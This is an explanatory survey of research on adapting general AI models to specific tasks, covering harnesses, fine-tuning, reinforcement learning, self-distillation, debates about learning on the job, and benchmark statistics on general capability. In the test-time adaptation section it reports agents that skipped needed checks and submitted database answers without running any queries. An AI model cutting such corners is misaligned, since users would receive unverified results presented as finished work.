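# Whether adapting AI models to specific tasks is limited by their general capability

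## What adaptation is, and how to tell what limits it

A general AI model is a large neural network that its developer trains on material from many fields, so that other people can use it for work the developer never had in mind. Law firms, hospitals, software companies and laboratories fit such models to their own tasks by writing instructions, connecting the model to their files, building software around it, or training it further. Adaptation covers all of these methods, whether or not they change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

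Researchers and companies disagree about what limits the result of adaptation. It may be the model's general capability, meaning what it can do across many unrelated tasks before anyone adapts it. It may be specialisation, the part of adaptation that changes the model's weights for one domain. Or it may be local information, meaning an organisation's own facts, habits and standards that public training data do not contain. Anyone deciding whether to train a model or wait for the next general one is assuming one of these answers is right.

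### How developers make a general model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean huge numbers of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run these examples through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Finally, developers integrate the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters.

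Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone starts from an existing model. That starting point is the base model, whether it is raw or already trained to follow instructions. If the base model is open-weight, others can download its weights and train it further.

### Ways to adapt one, from cheap to expensive

The easiest way to adapt a model is to put instructions in its input, sometimes with a few worked examples. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, and it works only while the instructions remain in the input. Instructions can set format, tone and procedure, but they do little for a skill the model lacks. *Agent Harness Design*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns that loading prompts with instructions in advance does not scale across many tasks.

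Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input. This suits facts that are new, private or too numerous to train into the model. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval lets a model reason over the text it is given instead of relying on what it already knows, and that this is easier. It can still be hard, though. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the software company C3 AI, whose proprietary Type System does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of the strongest general models to around 60%.

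Those agents and tools belong to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, working steps and checks. Changing the harness can change a score substantially without changing the model's weights. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let it filter the output of its own tools. An engineer at Anthropic reports that better prompts and harnesses lifted Claude well above its baseline in interface design and long coding jobs, but that the gains then reached a limit.

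The remaining methods train the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, targeted set of examples or tasks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small add-on, giving W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The add-on's rank, the dimension B and A share, determines how much it can store. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the add-on's capacity. For reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 add-on was enough. The company's explanation is that this kind of training gives the add-on little information to store. For example, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts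 each, at one bit of feedback per attempt, provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. It is better at changing behaviour than at teaching facts. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that numerical facts were much harder to teach this way than categorical ones, and it reviews earlier work suggesting that training on new knowledge can lead a model to make things up more often. Narrow training also causes forgetting, the loss of other abilities.

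RL takes even more resources, because the model has to make many attempts and something has to score them. How much it can add depends heavily on the base model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string by one place, and adding three to its first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly, yet solved none of the held-out problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. RL then failed to improve two of the models, because they produced no correct answers to reward in training. When Qu first showed one of those two, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked examples of mixed problems, it solved 6% of problems at the first attempt before RL and 45% after. The third model, Gemma, went from zero to 48% without any such examples. Its logs recorded chance solutions to 6 of the 2,000 training problems, and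 rewarding those was apparently enough. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL also preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task, because it settled on solutions close to the model's original behaviour.

Continued pre-training, usually the most expensive route, trains a model further on large amounts of domain text before fine-tuning. It is meant to change what the model knows about a field, and companies that build their own legal models have used it. The main risk is forgetting, as Thede and Chen (2026) explain in *Replay on Demand*, and the usual remedy is replay, which mixes general data back into the training. Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that it increased the efficiency of the target data by a factor of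 up to 1.87 in small models.

Training a model on domain text alone may teach it little. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Llama2-7B on four-option questions about events later than its training data. It scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Continued pre-training on articles about the events raised the score to 32.9%, while retrieval raised it to 67.2%. The 32.9% probably understates what continued pre-training can do, because the team trained only a LoRA add-on in the model's attention layers, a setup that Thinking Machines found weak.

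None of these methods makes a deployed model improve lastingly from its own experience, and researchers dispute how much learning on the job matters.

### Three answers and their predictions

The three candidate limits predict different things when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| If the limit is… | A better base model arrives | More domain training | Better documents |
|---|---|---|---|
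| General capability | Large gain, even with little adaptation | Small gain, which the next base model overtakes | Small gain |
| Specialisation | Small gain until someone repeats the domain training | Large gain | Small gain |
| Local information | Small gain | Small gain, unless the training set holds the organisation's own material | Large gain, even for an older model |

Specialisation and local information overlap in practice, because a company can train a model on its private files as well as let the model retrieve them. The test that separates the two is whether public material from the same field would have worked equally well.

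Each row has some supporting evidence. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for education, general models matched or passed the scores of two education-specialised models within months, through ordinary version updates. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, calls this a rising floor: general models are now pre-trained on so much specialist text that separate domain training adds less. In support of specialisation, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that exposing a model to domain data early, during pre-training, brings gains that replay in later training does not replace. In *MedMeta* (2026), a medically tuned model lost most of its advantage over its general counterpart once both were given the relevant studies. The limit therefore probably differs by task.

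### A toy model of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise performance most, with the others held fixed. Suppose that the chance of success on a task is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

success = g × s × c

Here g stands for general capability, s for specialisation and c for local information. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

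| Case | g | s | c | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Perfect specialisation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Perfect local information | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Stronger model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| Stronger model, perfect specialisation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Stronger model, perfect local information | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

General capability is the bottleneck at the starting point, where switching to the stronger model adds almost 29 percentage points and perfecting the specialisation adds only four. Once the stronger model is in place, fixing the documents brings the largest remaining gain, about 16 points. The bottleneck moved because g rose to match or exceed s and c, which had not changed. A study's correct finding about what limits weak models may therefore not hold for stronger ones.

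The arithmetic depends on comparing steps of equal size in points. A 10% proportional increase in any one factor raises the product by 10%. In practice, the effort each step takes matters as much as its size, so an easy fix to the documents may be worth making long before c is the lowest number.

The product form comes from economics. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces it to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which holds that small differences in quality compound when every step has to go well. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the same idea to jobs in which machines take over some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a stricter form, in which the scarcest task caps output. In the toy model, this stricter form would keep success at or below 0.5 until g improved, however good the training and the documents were.

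### Complements and substitutes

Adaptation and general capability are complements if adaptation adds more to a strong model than to a weak one. They are substitutes if it adds less, because the strong model can already do what the adaptation would supply. The toy model assumes they are complements by multiplying them, so perfect specialisation adds 4 points when g is 0.5 and 7.2 points when g is 0.9.

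Real harnesses show both patterns. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. Replacing a minimal harness with a richer one, OpenHands, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points for its stronger successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. This is partly because the newer model had fewer failures left to fix, but the richer harness also eliminated a smaller share of them, 16% compared with 29% for the older model. This looks like substitution. On ProgramBench, where the model must write a whole program from scratch, the order reversed, and only the latest models consistently did better with an elaborate harness. The paper suggests that developers may have trained recent models specifically on fault repair. If so, some of their apparent general capability on SWE-bench Verified is specialisation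 from that training.

Zhu and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a mid-tier model with a good harness will match a frontier model without one, at least for everyday personal work. Their best evidence is a test by the software company LangChain in which harness changes alone raised task completion from 52.8% to 66.5%. The test used only one model, so it does not show whether a weaker model would have gained more.

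Fine-tuning data raise a subtler version of the problem. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), researchers found that a multiplicative law for model size and fine-tuning data predicted translation results better than an additive one. It is tempting to read this as support for the toy model, but their law multiplies errors instead of successes:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

L is the model's prediction error, X is its size, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is a floor that neither size nor data can lower; A, α and β are fitted constants. Doubling the data removes the same fraction of the avoidable error, the part above E, at every model size. A larger model has less avoidable error, so the extra data reduce its error by a smaller absolute amount. Whether model size and fine-tuning data count as complements therefore depends on the scale used to measure the gain.

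### What can spoil a comparison

The most common problem is comparing unequal base models. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general model from 2024, to classify terrorist attacks and reached 75.46% accuracy, against 79.34% for ConfliBERT, an older model pre-trained on texts about conflict. ModernBERT also benefited from newer methods and far more data, so the four-point gap does not isolate the value of domain pre-training and might well be larger between equal bases. Prior training needs to match as well as size and architecture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which one RL recipe brought strong gains on a Qwen model and failed entirely on a Llama model, which had seen less reasoning material before RL began. *No Second Run* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which several base models received the same 6.33 billion tokens of fine-tuning data and no RL, so differences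 afterwards mainly reflect the base.

Tools need the same care because testing an agent means testing its harness and model together, as Anthropic points out. Hu and colleagues found that changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 22.8-point difference between Claude models in a fixed harness. A harness can also add capability from outside the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini improved when it wrote its own harness and improved more when stronger models wrote one for it. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also adds outside capability, but does so by changing the model's weights.

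The way models are graded can also affect the comparison. In the test on recent events by Yang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning scored 83.2%, well ahead of retrieval. But the fine-tuned model had an extra output layer trained to pick among the options, while the team scored the other versions by the probability they assigned to each answer letter. Some of the lead may come from training on the multiple-choice format.

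Adaptation methods also differ in cost, which isn't reflected in their scores. On another set of software faults, Hu and colleagues recorded about 370,000 tokens (word fragments) of input per task for Qwen3-Max in the minimal harness and 1.07 million in the elaborate one. Training is paid for mostly up front, whereas long inputs add to the cost of every request, so the cheaper method for a hundred documents can be more expensive for a million.

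## Arguments from how models learn

People with only a general education usually become good at a job by doing it. A model that learned this way would need little adaptation by others, because it would pick up an organisation's facts and habits as it worked. Since 2025, several writers on AI have debated how far current models fall short of this, and whether this or a simpler weakness limits them at work.

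### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave the best-known version of the argument in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them 5 out of 10, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. He wrote that human workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. A model does some of this within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one and kept replacing its bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but it had lost that improvement by the next session.

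Users can write down what went wrong and put it in the next prompt. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student, who has also never played. He doesn't think RL fine-tuning can substitute for how people learn, because his human editors improved without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work.

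By the end of that year AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice tasks, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that these tasks are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI is not close if they won't. One answer is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. This is a textbook problem for deep learning, as an AI researcher told her, but the lab would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task,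 and these would not be worth their cost.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, adds a reason why prepared tasks cannot cover the rest. The RL that companies rely on needs tasks whose results software can check. Patel argues that the tasks also have to be "grindable", meaning developers can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of the same situation. Coding qualifies, because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program. An order on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand bots working through its checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites first. Patel thinks this helps explain why computer use had improved more slowly than coding. Starting a business or winning a court case is even less grindable, because the result may take years to arrive and nobody can rerun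 events to find out which action produced it. A learner in such a field gets few examples, so it has to learn a lot from each.

Learning from long tasks takes a lot of computation, even when developers can replay them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers software tasks of about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time. If each attempt uses one million output tokens, which is a guess, a pass-or-fail result gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens.

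The argument is weakest on how far training on replayable tasks carries over to other work. Patel leaves open whether enough practice on varied tasks could produce a model that learns any job within one long session. His main evidence against this is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse when users give them long ones. This evidence is weak, and Patel says he may be reading too much into the remark.

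### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens sees 100,000 times as many as a person does, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as many.

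He takes up several objections. Evolution might count as human pre-training, but the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a trained brain's connections. Sight and other senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, yet people born without one of those senses have the same general intelligence. The last objection is that the brain is simply bigger, and larger models need less data. Patel answers it with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs:

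loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides computing power well between model size and data, the two fractions have similar values. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could roughly double without raising the loss. With β at about 0.28, the model could then reach the same loss with about a tenth of the data. That tenfold reduction is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

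*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison between how quickly people and deep learning systems learn. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours already has nearly two decades of experience in seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the ladders, platforms and monsters in a simple video game. Players needed less than two minutes for the original and more than twenty for the disguised version. On this view, learning speed depends mostly on what the learner already knows. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that no existing general algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours, even after eighteen years of varied experience. If one could, he argued, somebody would have built self-driving cars that way.

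Extra computing power can replace some real experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learned a simulation of each Atari game it played and planned inside it. This let it beat the human baseline on average across a set of games after about two hours of play on each. Nobody has yet shown a similar simulation rich enough for the range of work language models do.

For adaptation, the amount of training an already trained model needs to learn one more skill matters more than comparisons of total data since birth. Patel says that each new skill requires hundreds of experts to write examples, and that during RL the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem a student would try once or twice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that the same models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt. These observations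 are compatible because Patel is describing changes to the model's weights, while the single example works through context.

### Greenblatt, Lambert and specialisation in layers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Patel's first essay in June 2025. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful but doubted that RL differs from it in kind. He guessed that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that the brain does something like an RL update when this happens. A model could do the same with feedback from colleagues and its own checks. Models were less sample-efficient than people, and worse at judging their own work reliably enough that training could not exploit errors in those judgements. Greenblatt called both differences quantitative and said they were shrinking, though he offered little public evidence that they were.

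He also disagreed with Patel about the main bottleneck, and thought that most useful tasks were limited by something other than models' inability to learn on the job. He said coding agents could not match people given three hours for a task, usually because the agents were bad at being agents or were confused. Podcast editing might be an exception, but he expected ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL to solve Patel's problem there.

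That judgement describes the models of mid-2025. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so confusion on three-hour tasks now explains much less. In the toy model, g has risen, and more of the remaining failures come from what an agent fails to learn about its workplace. Greenblatt may well have been right about 2025, but Patel's diagnosis may fit 2026 better.

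Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the goal of human-like learning in his newsletter Interconnects in the second half of 2025. He calls continual learning a systems problem. He argues that Patel's models did poorly partly because nobody gives a model all the relevant material from their job in a form it can use. By one model's estimate, everything Lambert had published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some models' input, but he had never tried giving it all to one. He recommends "more context and more horsepower", with better software to select what goes into the model's input.

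Patel's first essay gives a counterexample to this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions to save space. It would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better summaries would fix that problem, but it isn't obvious that they would capture skills that nobody can put into words, like those in the saxophone comparison.

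Other critics reply that firms can specialise a model repeatedly. A legal AI company could fine-tune a general model for law and then for each country, and a large law firm could train the result further on its own work, perhaps with a version for each department. This works best when many people share a task, because they also share the cost of training. Patel accepts that AI companies can afford very inefficient training on common tasks because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. The biologist's lab is the only customer for its task, so the approach suits it least. Products available in mid-2026 fit this pattern. The code-completion model in the editor Cursor learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, namely which suggested edits people accept.

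Firms have so far made only limited use of layered specialisation. Its supporters say that general models improve too quickly for more of it to be worthwhile, but they expect firms to turn to it if that progress stalls.

### Memory in context and memory in weights

All users share the same model weights, but each session has its own context, which is the text in the model's input. As the model processes this text, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a KV cache, which it uses to process later tokens. When the session ends, the cache is deleted without changing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

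Patel illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

- **Context:** the model has 80 layers, and each stores a key and a value for 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers in each and 2 bytes per number. That makes 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 320 KB, for every token. In bits it is about 2.6 million.
- **Weights:** 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion training tokens, come to about 0.075 bits per token.

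The first figure is about 35 million times the second. Patel uses this ratio to explain why models learn so much faster from context than from training.

The ratio compares storage space, which is not the same as learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which token it has just read. The rest of the 2.6 million bits hold results that the model computed from the text, and many of them are probably redundant. The 0.075 bits are an average over an enormous and repetitive collection, so they do not show how much a model can learn from a particular document. If a company trained the same model on 200,000 tokens of its own documents, the weights would have 5.6 million bits for each token, about twice the figure for context. Lack of room in the weights therefore poorly explains why fine-tuning learns slowly. More likely explanations are how well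 each update uses the example and what it overwrites.

The figure of 320 KB per token does show why long contexts need so much memory. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, a cache for Lambert's 500,000 tokens would take 164 gigabytes, more than the 140 gigabytes for the weights, and each user would need a separate cache. Newer designs compress the cache or read only parts of it, and Patel doubts that architecture is the fundamental obstacle.

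Experience stored as text, rather than in weights, has the practical advantage that it can still be used after a change of model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that keep their weights fixed and store what they learn from feedback. The stored experience remained useful when the researchers moved it from one model to another, in both directions. A company that trains its experience into one model's weights has to repeat the training when a better base model comes out. However, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stored experience helps only as far as the model can learn from context, and that it can degrade as it accumulates.

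### On-policy self-distillation

Patel wrote in 2025 that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models. A year later he thought several ideas ought to work, and he gave most space to on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to act without certain material as it would act with it. It goes as follows:

1. The model receives a question and writes an answer. In this role it is the student.
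2. A copy of the model receives the same question with extra material, such as an expert's worked answer. This copy is the teacher.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and computes, at each token, how likely each possible next token is given the extra material.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. If x is the question, c the extra material and y_t the student's token at position t, the training signal for that token is

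log [ P(y_t | x, c, earlier tokens) / P(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

This value is positive if the extra material makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ordinary RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Imitating a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into, while on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. On-policy distillation also doesn't need a score for the result or repeated attempts, so it is attractive for work that nobody can replay. Applied Compute's *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, a vendor's account of its own service, reports using it on records of such work.

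Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether self-distillation could teach a model facts. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B had not seen in training. They then asked the model direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

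| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval, always given the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as retrieval, even though the model answered without access to the article. When one model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training on the next began. This is probably because the teacher starts out as the same model as the student, so its answers stay fairly close to what the student would have written. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning.

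The success of self-distillation depended on the base model. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to small models' weaker in-context learning. A small model makes little use of the worked answer it is given, so it is a poor teacher. All three models belong to one family, but the trend suggests that this form of specialisation complements general capability.

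Thinking Machines tried a related method on its own internal documents. Training Qwen3-8B on them raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. When general chat made up 30% of the training data, the model scored 36% on company questions and 79% on following instructions. Thinking Machines then distilled from the original model, which had not seen the documents, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. This teacher knew less about the company than the student did, but it helped restore the student's ability to follow instructions.

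Later results are less encouraging. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five models that reason at length before answering, with full solutions as the extra material. All five got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Distillation from a larger model raised its score to 39.2% when the larger model was not shown the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0% when it was. The team argues that a teacher model given the answer expresses less uncertainty, so training penalised words such as "wait" and "maybe", with which these models start to check and correct themselves. The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed to write very long answers.

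Forgetting also returned when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks in *Denser ≠ Better*. Models trained with a self-distillation method called SDPO forgot more than those trained with standard RL, and sometimes collapsed. The method also has trouble with skills a model lacks completely. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports only marginal gains on problems that the student failed at every attempt, whereas training on answers written by the teacher still helped substantially. Qu's RL runs on five-digit strings also stalled when the base model produced no correct answers.

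### A test of context against weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two kinds of memory. The team gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four settings: one code repository, one set of simulated everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the team scored them before the agent learned from them. It then learned by keeping successful attempts in context, updating a LoRA add-on, or both. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same task.

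| What the agent changed | Success, mean of four settings | Success, database only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Context | 49.4% | 32.7% |
| Weights, by RL | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| Weights, by self-distillation (SDPO) | 27.1% | 27.8% |
| Context and weights, by RL | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Context and weights, by self-distillation | 48.2% | 30.6% |

These results fit Lambert's view. Putting earlier attempts in the model's context raised success by 20.6 points, and adding RL raised it by only another 2.2. Agents with that context spent fewer steps looking up how the code or the apps worked, but they also skipped checks they still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries, and adding RL got them to run queries again.

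The test favors context in some respects, because three of the series had only 21 or 22 tasks. In the database series, which had 44, RL alone matched context alone, so updating weights might work better over the months that Patel has in mind. The test also favors RL, because the agent could try every task 16 times from a fresh start and receive a score, which few jobs allow. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a much higher standard in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A system would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces, and add what it learns without overwriting earlier knowledge. In the test, people chose the tasks and supplied the grading.

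### Whether learning speed is part of general capability

Some of the dispute is about words. Greenblatt remarked that Patel used "intelligence" in an unusual way, since many people count how fast someone learns on the job as part of it. By 2026 Patel himself offered sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. If learning speed is part of general capability, Patel thinks general capability limits adaptation, and he and Greenblatt differ over which part of it was weakest in 2025. "Continual learning" can also be defined broadly. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies the term to agents that update either their stored notes or their weights, and by that definition Lambert's systems learn continually.

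Learning within a session fits the usual meaning of general capability, because a tester can measure it in an unadapted model by explaining the rules of an invented game and watching how quickly the model improves. Learning through changes to the weights fits less well, because the result also depends on the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues started from the same model and the same articles and got scores from 9% to 89%, depending on the training method and whether they first turned the articles into questions. A better method could therefore improve adaptation without changing the base model, although the self-distillation method worked only when the base model was good enough.

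Even once the terms are clear, Lambert and Patel disagree about the facts. Lambert expects ordinary progress in general models to produce learning on the job. Patel agrees that learning within a session is improving, but he sees little sign that training has become more sample-efficient in recent years, and he thinks lasting improvement requires changing the weights. One way to test this would be to give successive base models the same series of related tasks and measure how much each gains over a copy of itself without memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured this gain, but only for one model.

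A fast learner also needs material to learn from. Thinking Machines points out that a model which has never seen a company's documents can only guess at their contents, "regardless of model scale". A faster learner would need fewer of those documents, or fewer corrections from colleagues, but someone would still have to give it access to them.

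## Statistics across models: one general ability or many

Researchers use hundreds of models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to study whether models differ mainly in general capability or in which fields they are good at. They give each model a single number and use it to predict the model's results in every field, including coding, mathematics and law. If the predictions are good, general capability explains most of the differences between models. Specialisation also matters if some models do far better in one field than predicted.

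### The Rasch model and a term for specialisation

The simplest form of this test is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests taken by people:

P(success) = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ equals d, the chance of success is 50%. If a large general model has θ = 2 and a small one has θ = 0, the large model succeeds 73% of the time on a question with d = 1, and the small one 27%. On a harder question, with d = 3, the figures are 27% and 5%. The large model is more likely to succeed on every question because the formula does not include the question's subject.

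An extended version adds a term for specialisation:

P(success) = σ(θ − d + p·f)

The list f describes the question's features, such as how much it concerns law. The list p describes how far each feature moves the model's chance of success above or below what θ predicts. The term p·f is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If training on legal work gives the small model p = 3 for law and changes nothing else, its chance on a legal question with f = 1 and d = 1 is σ(0 − 1 + 3), or 88%, compared with 73% for the large model. Its chance on a medical question of the same difficulty stays at 27%.

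If p is large, the ranking of models changes from one field to the next, and one number per model cannot reproduce the results. The specialist overtakes the stronger model when p·f is greater than the difference in θ, which is 2 in this example. A leaning of 0.5 would therefore not be enough for the small model to catch up, but it could easily determine which of two leading models, with θ of 2.0 and 2.2, ranks higher in a field.

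### One number across many benchmarks

Psychologists first asked this question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported the same pattern in language models in 2024. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), they compared 591 models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Later papers cite different figures for how much of the variation this factor explained. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 66%, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives 85%.

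Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied principal component analysis to models' scores on standard benchmarks. This method finds a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. They used these combinations to predict how models would do on other tasks, including work as agents. Not all of the combinations were general, however. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe one as emphasising mathematics and coding and another as mainly reflecting programming.

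Newer samples also have one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in 156 models.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks share |
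| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, four subsets with no missing scores | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

Some of these percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they come from so few models. One of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's subsets has six models and thirteen benchmarks, and the scores of six models can vary along at most five dimensions, however many benchmarks are used. The general pattern also has exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a coding test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge.

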